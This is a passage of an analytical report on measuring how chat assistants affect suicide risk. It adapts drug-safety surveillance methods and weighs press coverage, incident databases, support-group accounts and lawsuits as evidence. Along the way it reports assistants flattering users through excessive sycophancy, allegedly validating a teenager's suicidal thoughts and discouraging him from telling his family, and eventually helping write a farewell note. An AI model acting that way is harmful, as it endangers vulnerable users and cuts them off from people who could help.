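# Measuring the net harms and benefits of chat assistants in mental health crises

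## What a net estimate means and what drug safety methods offer

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are general-purpose programs that reply to messages in everyday language. People use them for writing, programming and looking things up, and many also turn to them when they are thinking about suicide. According to a press headline quoted in *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), a post on the website Speaking of Suicide, more than a million people a week do so with ChatGPT alone. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, call this "off-label" support, after the medical term for giving a drug for a purpose that no regulator has approved. The term fits because, as of May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved no chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder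 (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026).

Relatives have blamed some deaths on conversations with chat assistants and have sued the companies. Other people say that ChatGPT saved their life. Deaths are much easier to count than prevented deaths. When someone dies after months of conversation, there is a death certificate, often a transcript, and a family who can report it. A person whose death was prevented may never mention the conversation, and usually cannot know whether it made the difference. A count that relies on reports will therefore overstate harm relative to benefit, even if the assistants prevent more deaths than they cause.

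Drug regulators have worked on a related problem for decades through pharmacovigilance, which is the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines after they reach the market. How much of their approach applies to chat assistants depends first on what one wants to estimate.

### The net effect

Take one user and one fixed period, say a year. Write Y(1) for the user's outcome with the assistant and Y(0) for the same user's outcome without it. If the outcome is death by suicide, each of these is 1 for death and 0 for survival. The effect on that user is Y(1) − Y(0), and the net effect is the sum over all users:

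Net effect = Σ [Y(1) − Y(0)]

Each person who dies because of the conversation adds 1 to the sum, and each person who lives because of it subtracts 1. People whose survival doesn't depend on the conversation add nothing. The sum is therefore deaths caused minus deaths averted, and a negative figure means the assistant saved lives on balance.

Nobody can observe both terms for the same user. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (Greenland, 2005) explains that only one of the alternative actions can take place, so the outcome of the other is counterfactual and logically impossible to observe. When a user dies, Y(1) is 1, but Y(0) may have been 1 as well (the person would have died anyway) or 0 (the assistant made the difference). Y(0) is also unknown for each user who survives.

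Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case of this kind. A young woman who died by suicide had confided in the assistant, which recommended 988, the US crisis line. It is unclear whether she contacted the line. Her mother believes the chatbot kept her from opening up to other people. This is a claim about Y(0), that without the assistant her daughter would have told someone and might have lived. The claim may well be right, but no transcript could confirm it, just as none could confirm a survivor's belief that the assistant saved them.

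The net effect is easier to estimate for a group than for an individual. *The role of causal inference in health services research II* defines the average effect as a risk difference, the probability of the outcome if everyone received an intervention minus the probability if no one did. Multiplying that difference by the number of users gives the net effect, but not how many deaths were caused and how many were prevented. One of the two probabilities is unobserved. Researchers usually estimate it from a second group that did the opposite, so the estimate is only as good as the similarity between the two groups.

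### Compared with what, and measured by what

"Without the assistant" needs a more precise definition. Greenland gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking and prevent it compared with smoking two packs a day. Speaking of its effect is therefore meaningless without specifying the comparison. A chat assistant could plausibly be compared with at least four alternatives.

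With no assistant, some users would have phoned a friend or a crisis line, and many would have told nobody. Speaking of Suicide points out that a large share of people with suicidal thoughts go without professional help. A search engine is a more specific alternative. It can show a crisis number and pages of information, but it does not hold a fluent, personalised conversation. A psychiatrist writing in Stuff in 2026 identifies that kind of conversation as the source of both the appeal and the risk of chat assistants.

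Human help is a more demanding comparison. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told Michigan Public that a person who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing suicide risk. That is hard to dispute as a standard of care, but it often does not describe what would have happened without the assistant. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people avoid helplines because they fear an involuntary psychiatric hold, and that others do not know the lines exist. Comparing the assistant with a good counsellor therefore measures how far it falls short of good care, but does not predict what would happen if the assistant were unavailable.

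For a company or a regulator, the most useful comparison is probably with a safer version of the same assistant, but people disagree about what "safer" means. One obvious design gives a crisis number at the first sign of distress and then declines to discuss the subject further. Transformer's commentary *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* argues that such reflexive referrals can produce shame and frustration, especially in people who already know the number. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026) compare the abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist who leaves when the conversation becomes difficult. Their evidence comes from psychotherapy and crisis lines, where broken-off contact tends to be associated with worse outcomes, and they concede that it does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful.

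The net effect of an assistant depends on what it is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people in some group of users die by suicide in a year with the assistant as it is. Suppose also that 1,050 would have died with no assistant, 1,020 with only a search engine, 900 with a better-designed assistant and 800 with prompt help from a trained counsellor. The net effect of the current assistant is then 50 fewer deaths, 20 fewer, 100 more or 200 more, and all four figures are correct.

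Greenland also warns that analysts should estimate the effect of an action somebody can take, and not simply assume the bad outcome is gone. If every assistant ended suicidal conversations immediately, there would be no more deaths after long ones. But some of the people who now die after long conversations would still die, after a shorter one or none, and some who now get through the night with an assistant's help might die.

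Choosing the outcome to measure takes as much care as choosing the comparator. Death is the most important outcome, but also the rarest. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. A study of deaths therefore needs a very large sample. Suicide attempts are more frequent, but finding them requires hospital records or honest answers. Suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life, is even more common but much harder to link to death. People can also move towards crisis and back within a single conversation, and Morrin and colleagues observe that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

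Help-seeking is the easiest outcome to look for in a transcript, at least in the form of a crisis referral, where the assistant advises the user to contact a helpline, a clinician or someone they trust. Yet the referral in the case above did not prevent the death. One measure can also improve while another worsens. An assistant could plausibly lower distress this evening but raise the risk over the following year by taking the place of friends. A single figure would hide that, which is one reason to follow Greenland in reporting several outcomes side by side, each with its period stated.

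### How drug surveillance works

Medicines go through trials before approval, but the trials are usually too small to reliably detect rare harms. They generally include no more than about 3,000 participants and tend to leave out people with several illnesses (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*). If none of 3,000 participants has a given reaction, the true risk could still be as high as about one in 1,000. Thalidomide is the standard example of what can follow. Reports of birth defects came before epidemiological confirmation, and the disaster led to modern drug safety surveillance.

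Surveillance begins with the spontaneous report, an unsolicited account of a suspected harm from a patient, relative, clinician or company. A good report gives the drug, dose, dates, batch and reason for treatment, and describes what happened. In the United States, these reports went for years into a database called FAERS. The FDA moved its contents to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, on 11 March 2026. According to the agency's slides, FAERS held about 24 million reports, going back to 1969. The data have weaknesses that a large number of reports does not fix. The FDA cautions that a report does not establish that the product caused the event, that many events go unreported, that publicity affects what people report, and that the data cannot be used to calculate how often a reaction occurs.

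The next step is signal detection. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests a new, potentially causal link between a treatment and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, that is likely enough to justify checking. Staff find signals by reading reports, analyzing them statistically, or both. The usual statistic, disproportionality, measures whether an outcome makes up a larger share of the reports for one product than for others.

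Assessors then go back to the single cases. They remove duplicates and check whether the reaction began after the drug, whether another illness or medicine could explain it, and whether a larger dose brought a stronger reaction. They give particular weight to whether the reaction fades when the patient stops the drug (a dechallenge) and whether it returns when the patient takes the drug again (a rechallenge). They then place each case in a category, from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unassessable". In the European Union, a validated signal then goes to a rapporteur or a lead member state, who has 30 days to decide whether the Union's risk assessment committee should examine it. The European Medicines Agency stresses that even a confirmed signal does not prove that the drug caused the reaction.

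The denominator of a rate is the number of people who took the drug, including those who had no adverse event. Researchers get it from prescription and health records, which also let them follow larger and more varied populations for longer than a trial can. Studies based on these records compare people who took a drug with people who did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. Randomised trials address this by assigning treatment at random, so that the untreated group gives a fair estimate of Y(0) for the treated group. Regulators weigh trial results from before and after approval alongside the other evidence.

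In the last step, a regulator may act on the signal, with measures that range from changing the product information or restricting who can take the drug to suspending it or removing it from the market. Many signals are not confirmed on evaluation, and the guideline calls these refuted signals. A company that finds an urgent problem must notify the authorities within three working days.

The European definition allows for drug safety signals that are "either adverse or beneficial", but the authorities consider only adverse ones when they monitor EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected reactions. This makes sense for medicines, because trials have already estimated their benefits before the first spontaneous report arrives. Chat assistants reached people in crisis without any such estimate, so a reporting system that copied this practice would collect evidence of their harms but not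 of their benefits, and a net estimate needs both.

### Algorithmovigilance

The idea of extending these methods to software is a few years old. Peter Embí, a physician who then headed the Regenstrief Institute, a health research organisation in Indianapolis, coined the term algorithmovigilance in a 2021 commentary. It means evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. In slides for a US government advisory committee, Embí (2024) likens it to pharmacovigilance. The commentary accompanied an IBM study of ways to remove bias from programs that predict postpartum depression, according to Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021). Predicting postpartum depression is a defined task, done in a clinic with staff and records.

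Balendran and colleagues worked the proposal out in *npj Digital Medicine* under five principles.

| Principle | Practice for medicines | Proposal for AI in health care |
|---|---|---|
| Post-approval evaluation | Safety studies in larger, more varied populations; periodic safety reports | Repeat testing with data from other institutions and later dates; study of effects on staff and patients |
| Case reporting | Reports from patients, clinicians and companies to central databases | Reports from anyone in contact with the system, with its version and the events before the error |
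| Data standardisation | A common medical vocabulary and report format | A common vocabulary for data, models and training |
| Causality assessment | Dechallenge, rechallenge and graded categories | Reproducing the error; testing each component's part in it |
| Dissemination | Leaflets that list side effects by frequency | Similar documents for clinicians and patients; a public database of known harms |

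Case reporting is the easiest drug safety method to apply to chat assistants. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) proposes adapting the Yellow Card scheme, the British system for reporting side effects, to mental health harms linked to AI. *Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint, offers a neutral vocabulary for such reports, in which "digital adverse events" are bad outcomes that occur after someone uses a system, whether or not the system caused them. Little of this was in use by the autumn of 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) cites the lack of surveillance data as one reason for studying 185 accounts that people had volunteered, and it declines to estimate prevalence or cause.

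Causality assessment from drug safety only partly transfers to chat assistants. After a suicide, investigators cannot stop the exposure to see whether the harm resolves (dechallenge) or restart it to see whether the harm returns (rechallenge). But an investigator who has the transcript and access to the same model version can resend the same messages, hundreds of times if necessary, and measure how often the dangerous reply recurs. A pathologist cannot repeat a drug's effect in a patient who has died. Resending the messages gives good evidence about the product's behaviour, but none about Y(0), what the person would have done without the conversation.

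### Where the drug analogy strains

Companies update chat assistants that people are already using, whereas a drug's tablets are chemically the same from batch to batch. Morrin and colleagues describe a 40-turn test by OpenAI in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies on suicide and self-harm as the conversation grew longer, while the October version held up better. A report that lists the product only as "ChatGPT" or "GPT-5" could therefore refer to versions with different risks, and by the time a slow study has measured one version, its users may have moved on to another. For this reason, Balendran and colleagues suspect that existing drug reporting programmes will not be enough.

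Dose is even harder to define. One user asks a single question, and another exchanges thousands of messages over several months. Counting messages may miss what matters, since an hour discussing recipes is not the same exposure as an hour discussing wanting to die. Epidemiologists have debated a similar problem with obesity. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* describes Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman's view that "the effect of obesity" is ill defined, because exercise and liposuction may lower weight equally but affect mortality differently. The article objects that such strictness would stop researchers from studying obesity, high blood pressure and other states as causes at all. For chat assistants, a workable middle course is to define exposure by a dated event, such as the first time a user discloses suicidal thoughts to a particular version of the assistant.

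Unlike the contents of a drug, a chatbot's replies depend partly on the user's illness. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with 30 combinations of psychiatric vulnerability and conversational purpose. Worrying replies varied with both the vulnerability and the purpose, and built up over successive turns. An average over all users could therefore be near zero while one group benefits and another is in real danger, so a net estimate for the whole population is a poor guide to whom to protect.

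Chat assistants are not prescribed, so there are no prescription records to show who has used them. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information, twice the share in 2024. When use is this common, knowing that someone has ever used a chatbot is not very informative. The companies hold conversation logs far more detailed than any prescription database, but the logs don't show whether a user is still alive. Morrin and colleagues want clinicians to report suspected episodes, and patients to donate transcripts with consent for linkage to their health records. This would connect some conversations to health outcomes, though mainly for people who reach a clinician.

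The most serious problem is that users choose their own exposure, often when they are at their worst. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* describes how existing or unrecognised symptoms may drive unhealthy chatbot use, which then makes the condition worse. Drug researchers call the general problem confounding by indication, in which people take a product because of the condition that raises their risk. Greenland's algebra shows that if researchers use another group's outcome in place of Y(0), their estimate is off by the true Y(0) minus that group's outcome.

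Suppose, again with invented figures, that people who discuss suicide with an assistant die by suicide at a rate of 60 per 100,000 a year, that the same people would have died at a rate of 70 without it, and that the rate among non-users is 15. Comparing users with non-users suggests that the assistant causes 45 extra deaths per 100,000 a year, when it actually prevents 10. The error of 55 is the difference between the users' rate without the assistant (70) and the non-users' rate (15). Of the three rates, the 70 is the only one that a registry could not supply.

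## Case reports from the press, lawsuits and support groups

Most of what the public knows about deaths linked to chat assistants comes from relatives, lawyers and reporters, who describe one case at a time. Like spontaneous reports about medicines, these accounts can reveal an unexpected harm and suggest how it comes about, but they cannot show how often it happens. Researchers have gathered cases from news articles, a support group's web form and public databases of AI incidents, and lawsuits have added more.

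### Counting articles and counting people

Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed the press coverage. They searched Google News for articles published since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and screened the first 100 results for each query. They kept 71 of 214 articles, each about a specific person who had died or whose mental health had worsened around the time of using a chatbot. These articles covered 36 cases.

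Most of the outcomes were severe. Of the 61 articles whose outcome the reviewers could code, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital admission. Deaths were described in 19 of the 21 articles on minors and 17 of the 35 on adults. The documentation was thin, with chat logs or screenshots as the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles and police or medical records in only one. Only four of the full set of 71 articles explicitly mentioned another possible explanation.

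These figures are shares of articles, although the review's abstract calls the 61 "cases". A death that ten newspapers cover therefore counts ten times as much as a hospital admission that only one covers. For illustration, if 10 of the 36 cases were suicides with an average of 3.5 articles each, and the other 26 had one article each, then 35 of the 61 articles would be about suicide, as in the review, but only 10 of the 36 people (28%) would have died that way. The real split could be quite different. The review does not give it, though its published dataset might allow someone to work it out. The same problem affects the figures on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters. All ten articles about it involved minors, and eight reported a suicide, which could mean anywhere from one to eight deaths.

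All 71 articles appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, although the search covered more than three years. Media attention probably did intensify in this period, as Chung and colleagues say, but there was plenty of earlier coverage. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) cites three news stories from October 2024 about a teenager in Florida whose mother blamed Character.AI for his death. The law firm Edelson PC (2026) dates its suit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, to August 2025. The search method is the most likely explanation. If Google News ranked recent pages higher, a limit of 100 results per query would have cut off the older ones. The review is therefore best read as a sample of about four months of news, and it cannot show when the harms began or whether they are becoming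 more common.

Incident databases draw on the same news stories. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* compares two of them, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. It covers US incidents in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The researchers used a language model to find matching entries and then inspected the results.

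| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database: harms the language model counted in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| AI Incident Database: entries about an individual case | 2 | 6 |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor: individual cases, without duplicates and composite stories | 1 | 3 (four harms) |

Two composite entries produced almost all of the very large 2025 figure. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal ideation, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. Six entries remain after excluding these two and three reports of safety tests that involved no real user. In the OECD monitor, entries per individual case rose from 8 to about 26, so publicity grew much faster than the number of identifiable people.

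One composite is the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth*, which combines ten articles from five days in November 2025 that don't stem from a single event. Two are opinion pieces, and one item appears twice because two local broadcasters published it. Another article reports OpenAI's figures on users who show signs of mania or psychosis each week, and the monitor's automatic note presents those figures as evidence of a causal link. The figures don't show causation, because they count people who show signs of a crisis while using ChatGPT, whatever caused it. Some of those people may also have benefited from the conversation, so the figures are closer to a measure of exposure than to a count of harms.

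### Reports from users and relatives

The Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal, collected its cases through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, a paper by researchers at King's College London and the group's chief executive, analyses the responses from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026. The researchers discarded duplicates and answers with too little detail, which left 95 accounts from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each account, and a third rater settled their disagreements.

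Four accounts reported a death by suicide. Eleven mentioned suicidal ideation, seven of them first-hand, and three mentioned a suicide attempt. Delusions were far more common, and 102 accounts clearly described them. The raters agreed on every death but could not check any of them, because the group had removed names and contact details. Removing these details protects the families, but it also means nobody can tell from the data whether any of the four people who died also appear in the press review or in a lawsuit. Adding the sources together could therefore count some deaths twice.

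Isolation appears in 84% of second-hand accounts and 31% of first-hand ones, loss of insight in 60% and 22%, and the breakdown of a relationship in 48% and 19%. Relatives may notice what a person in the middle of a delusion cannot, or they may write mainly about the most severe cases. First-hand accounts more often describe the chatbot encouraging harm (21%, against 1% of second-hand accounts), probably because users had read the conversations and many relatives had not. Every report of a death is second-hand, so it comes from someone who saw the person withdraw but may know little about what the assistant wrote.

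Some of the differences come from the questionnaire. Relatives were not asked about earlier diagnoses, and only 9% of their accounts mention a psychiatric one, compared with 55% of users' accounts. Readers who miss this might conclude that chatbots were making previously healthy people ill. Relatives were also asked to tick the type of harm the chatbot had "caused" from a list, and were not asked about benefits.

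Most of the 86 accounts that date the start of the harm place it in the second or third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory across conversations and acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model excessively sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A harmful product change would produce this pattern, but the researchers point out that growth in the number of users would too.

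The form's dates could also make a constant rate of harm appear to peak in mid-2025. It opened in August 2025, when people whose trouble had started that spring were likely to be looking for help. It closed in early February, so anyone who became ill in December had only weeks to find the group and write to it. The form also opened in the same month as the Raine family's lawsuit, and publicity may have added to the peak through stimulated reporting, a rise in reports without a rise in harm. Users of other assistants could serve as a comparison, because an update to GPT-4o should not have affected them, but only seven accounts named Claude and eight named Gemini.

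### How a death becomes a case

Sophie Rottenberg, whose mother's account of a hidden crisis appeared earlier, died in February 2025 at the age of 29. Her family did not know that she had been confiding in ChatGPT. Months later, her best friend asked to look through her laptop "for one more thing" and found the log, her mother, Laura Reiley, told RNZ's *'The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note'*. Without that request, her suicide would have had no known connection to AI. Her parents decided not to sue, but Reiley, a journalist, wrote about her daughter in the New York Times. The AI Incident Database now has an entry for the death that draws on The Times' *My daughter used ChatGPT as a therapist, then took her own life* (2025).

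Case ascertainment is the epidemiological term for finding events and counting them as cases. Here it begins when someone finds the conversations. A death is missed if the phone stays locked, the user deleted the chats, or nobody thinks to look. Deaths of people who lived alone are probably easier to miss than those of teenagers whose parents have their devices, which may be one reason minors feature so heavily in the press.

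The family then has to believe that the assistant mattered and be willing to talk about a suicide in public. Grief and shame keep some families silent. Others may read a log full of kind replies and see nothing to complain about, even if the conversations did harm by replacing other help.

Many cases become public through a lawyer. Fifteen-year-old Mathias Habib died in Lebanon in April 2026. The police examined his devices, and his family heard nothing for three months, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). His father eventually reached lawyers in the United States and became the first plaintiff from the Middle East in the coordinated suits against OpenAI. Most bereaved families outside the United States will never join such a suit. Lawyers also have reason to prefer cases they can win, which tend to be those with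 young victims, shocking transcripts and companies with money.

Lawsuits, in turn, attract press coverage. Of the 45 articles for which Chung and colleagues could code legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. The reviewers suggest that a complaint gives a journalist a ready-made story, people to name and transcripts to quote. A death without a lawsuit gives reporters less material, and lawsuits become less newsworthy as more are filed. The databases then collect this coverage, mostly in English.

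Publicity can raise the number of reported deaths even when the actual number stays the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that conversations with an assistant contribute to 100 deaths each year. In the first year, relatives find the log in 40 cases, half of those families are willing to speak, and half of the willing families reach a lawyer or a reporter, so the public hears of 10 deaths. If news coverage then leads twice as many families to find the logs, the public hears of 20 deaths the next year.

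These counts would be the same whether chat assistants had averted no deaths or 10,000. When someone survives a crisis after talking to an assistant, there is no estate to sort through and no claim for damages. Each collection's rules would also exclude that person. The press review included only articles about a deterioration or crisis, the Human Line Project asked about harm, and the two databases record harms and hazards.

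The counts are also not a reliable minimum for the number of deaths chatbots caused. A death is counted when someone suspects a chatbot played a part, so the counts include some deaths that would have happened anyway and miss many that nobody connected with a chatbot. The case reports don't show which error is larger.

### Judging cause in a single death

Drug assessors ask the same few questions about every case, and Rottenberg's death is well enough documented to try them.

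The timing is consistent with the assistant having contributed. Rottenberg left her job in 2024, travelled over the summer, and by the autumn was complaining of anxiety and poor sleep. According to a report by the US broadcaster NPR, published by MPR News, she set up ChatGPT as a therapist named Harry, using instructions she had found on Reddit, and was asking it for help early that autumn. By Thanksgiving she was talking about depression, and she died in early February. The conversations began before her death, but it is much less clear that they began before her illness, and her symptoms may well have led her to the assistant. Reiley claims only that it helped her daughter hide how ill she was, not that it made her ill.

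Rottenberg's case has strong alternative causes. She had depression and trouble sleeping, was looking for work and had a family history of depression. Her mother, quoted by Futurism, also described "a mix of mood and hormone symptoms". Any of these could have raised her risk without a chatbot. She had a therapist and attentive parents, so lack of care was not the obvious problem, but the therapist did not know that she was suicidal.

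Dose is hard to judge even with the full log. It runs to nearly 1,800 pages, but most of her use was for things like recipes, job applications and names for a puppy. Counting the exchanges about suicide by date would be more useful, though it could still mislead because people may write more on days when they feel worse.

Direct encouragement does not explain well how the conversations could have contributed to Rottenberg's death. The assistant suggested professional help, a list of emergency contacts and the 988 crisis line, and Connecticut Public (2026) describes its advice on anxiety as reasonable. It first refused to help write a farewell note but eventually did. That was a serious failure, but it probably came too late to explain why she wanted to die. In an essay reproduced by the blog Up@dawn 2.0 (2025), Reiley argues that "Harry didn't kill Sophie" but that the assistant catered to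 her impulse to hide the worst. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log at NPR's request, noticed that the assistant never explored why Rottenberg would not tell her therapist. Having somewhere to confide could have removed the pressure to tell a person who could act, but it could also have helped her through some bad nights, and the log is consistent with both.

A dechallenge, which means removing the suspected cause to see whether the harm stops, is impossible after a death. The nearest thing to one came in December, when, according to Reiley's essay, her daughter broke her "pact with Harry" and confided in her parents. If secrecy had been the whole problem, her risk should have fallen, yet she died two months later. This is only weak evidence against Reiley's explanation, because Reiley also says that her daughter never revealed how bad things were, and she may have gone on telling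 the assistant more than she told her family.

On the usual scale for drug reactions, the assistant's contribution to this death would be "possible", which applies when the timing fits but a disease could also explain the event. "Probable" requires the disease to be an unlikely explanation. Few suicides could meet that standard, because most people who die by suicide were ill or in distress beforehand. The Raine case would probably get the same grade, although the accusation is much worse. Edelson PC's complaint alleges that ChatGPT validated the boy's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. If the log supports this, the route to harm is far more direct than in Rottenberg's case, but there is still doubt about other causes and about what effect stopping the chats would have had. A scale that cannot separate the two cases is too coarse for this purpose. It would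 be better to grade the assistant's behaviour separately from its effect on the outcome, because the behaviour can often be established.

A chat log preserves the exact words on both sides, in order, whereas a drug report usually depends on what a patient or doctor remembers. The log can show when the user first mentioned suicide, what the assistant replied, whether it made a crisis referral and how its replies changed over time. Assessors can use it to correct a family's or company's impression of what happened. Without it, they often have very little evidence. In the press review, 38 of 71 articles had no information on the person's mental health history, and 31 of 61 did not indicate how intensively the person had used the chatbot.

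But a chat log records only the conversation. Rottenberg's cannot show whether she called 988 or what she told her friends, unless she mentioned it in the chat. Readers who know that a user died also tend to see more warning signs in the log. Investigators could reduce this problem by giving clinicians logs from people who died and from people in similar distress who survived, without revealing which is which. If the clinicians could not tell them apart, the alarming replies would appear to be common in crisis conversations and would do little to explain why one person died and another did not.

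### Lawsuits as evidence

The number of lawsuits is growing quickly, but it is a poor guide to the number of deaths. In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI from several California courts. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) described all 12 as wrongful death suits. But according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs discussed eight cases in their motion and counted five wrongful death claims, involving people aged 16 to 48. Even five is more than the three individual cases left in the OECD monitor for 2025 after cleaning, so the news-based count, which had been too high, was probably then too low.

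By 1 December 2026, the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News. Most accuse OpenAI of negligence, wrongful death or selling a defective product. The company argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability, while the families argue that its design is defective. This dispute, still unresolved at the start of December, is about which law applies, so its outcome will not show whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

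Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state might prove that charge without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The eight complaints also share outside lawyers and long identical passages, so as evidence they are closer to one report than to eight. The staff of a drug safety database would try to link such duplicates before counting them.

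Lawsuits also lag behind changes to the product. The *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, describes the coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The Habib suit concerns conversations in the spring of 2026, after OpenAI had changed its models and safeguards several times. A single total for "lawsuits against ChatGPT" therefore combines cases about different versions.

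A trial could still produce better evidence than any of the collections so far. Courts can order a company to hand over complete logs, records of which version a user had and the results of internal tests. They can also obtain medical records, which almost none of the press articles cited, and lawyers can question the experts on both sides. But a jury would decide only whether the company was legally responsible for one person's death. Nobody in the courtroom represents people the same product may have helped, so even many verdicts would contribute only to the harm side of a net estimate.

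Many cases will end before a verdict. In Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death, a federal judge rejected almost all of Character.AI and Google's attempts to have the case dismissed, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would be enough to win. In January 2026, the two companies agreed to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health harms, according to a CNN report cited in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. A settlement can compensate a family, but it ends the case without a finding on what caused the death.

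## Report statistics and the record of suicide alarms about medicines

Spontaneous reports don't show how many people use a product, so their totals can mislead. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a veterinary commentary, gives an example from human medicine. One painkiller had 727 reports of side effects in 2024 and another had 10, which may only mean that far more people take the first. Disproportionality analysis doesn't need the number of users because it compares the share of each product's reports that concern a given outcome.

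| | Suicide reports | All other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Product of interest | a | b |
| Comparison products | c | d |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the first product's share divided by the share for the comparison products:

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a database holds 100 reports about chatbots, 20 of them about suicide, and 10,000 reports about other products, 100 of them about suicide. The suicide shares are 20% and 1%, so the ratio between them is 20. Then a lawsuit makes the news and 80 more families report a suicide, with no change in anyone's risk. The chatbot share rises to 100 out of 180, or about 56%, and the ratio rises to about 56.

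Many analysts prefer a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, which is (a/b)/(c/d). *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, a cancer study that gives the usual formulas, counts an outcome as disproportionately reported if there are at least three reports and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is above 1. In the example, the odds ratio is about 25 before the publicity, with an interval from 15 to 42, and about 124 afterwards, with an interval from 87 to 176. Because a confidence interval accounts for chance but not for a change in who reports, the publicity makes the result look more certain as well as more alarming, with an interval that is narrower relative to the estimate.

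The ratio can also fall without any change in risk. If 400 users who felt helped sent reports to the same database, the suicide share would drop from 20% to 4%, and the PRR from 20 to 4. The size of the drop would depend on how many satisfied users wrote in, so it would be a poor way to weigh benefit against harm.

### What to compare a chatbot with

For most medicines, the "other reports" are about side effects such as rashes, nausea and headaches. Chatbots have no routine side effects of this kind, and people are unlikely to report a wrong answer about train times to a safety registry. Suicide would therefore make up a large share of chatbot reports even if chatbots were harmless, and comparing that share with the share for medicines would almost certainly produce a signal.

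In the accounts collected so far, the share reporting a suicide varies greatly with who collected them. Four of the 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project reported a suicide (about 2%), compared with 35 of the 61 press articles with a coded outcome (57%). Both collections are about the same kind of product, but if they were about different products, the PRR would be about 27.

Comparing one chatbot with the others would remove some of this distortion, but it would also hide any harm they all share. One product may also dominate the comparison. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, a single drug accounted for 51.3% of the pooled reports. When the researchers used that drug alone as the comparator, the signals for the other drugs became 4.8 times stronger. ChatGPT could easily account for a similar share of the reports about chatbots.

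Search engines and social networks are another possible comparison, since people in crisis use them too. This comparison would require a registry that collects reports about all these services on the same form, and a public equally ready to blame each of them. The least bad comparison is probably an earlier version of the same assistant, because the users and the reporting form stay much the same. But the reports would have to identify the version, and press attention can change a lot between versions.

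The method has many weaknesses, so its track record matters. Researchers have used better evidence to test earlier suicide alarms about three groups of medicines.

### Varenicline

Varenicline (Chantix) and bupropion (Zyban) help people stop smoking. In 2009 the US Food and Drug Administration required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on both drugs after case reports of serious changes in mood and behaviour in people taking them (FDA, 2016).

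In *Suicidal Behavior and Depression in Smoking Cessation Treatments*, Moore, Furberg and colleagues (2011) compared serious US reports from 1998 to September 2010 for varenicline (9,575 reports), bupropion as a smoking treatment (1,751) and nicotine replacement. The comparison is sensible because people use all three to quit, and some epidemiological studies had linked smoking or quitting itself to a higher risk of suicidal behaviour. However, it does not account for publicity. By the end of the period, varenicline and bupropion carried boxed warnings about suicidal behaviour, which may have prompted doctors and patients to report it.

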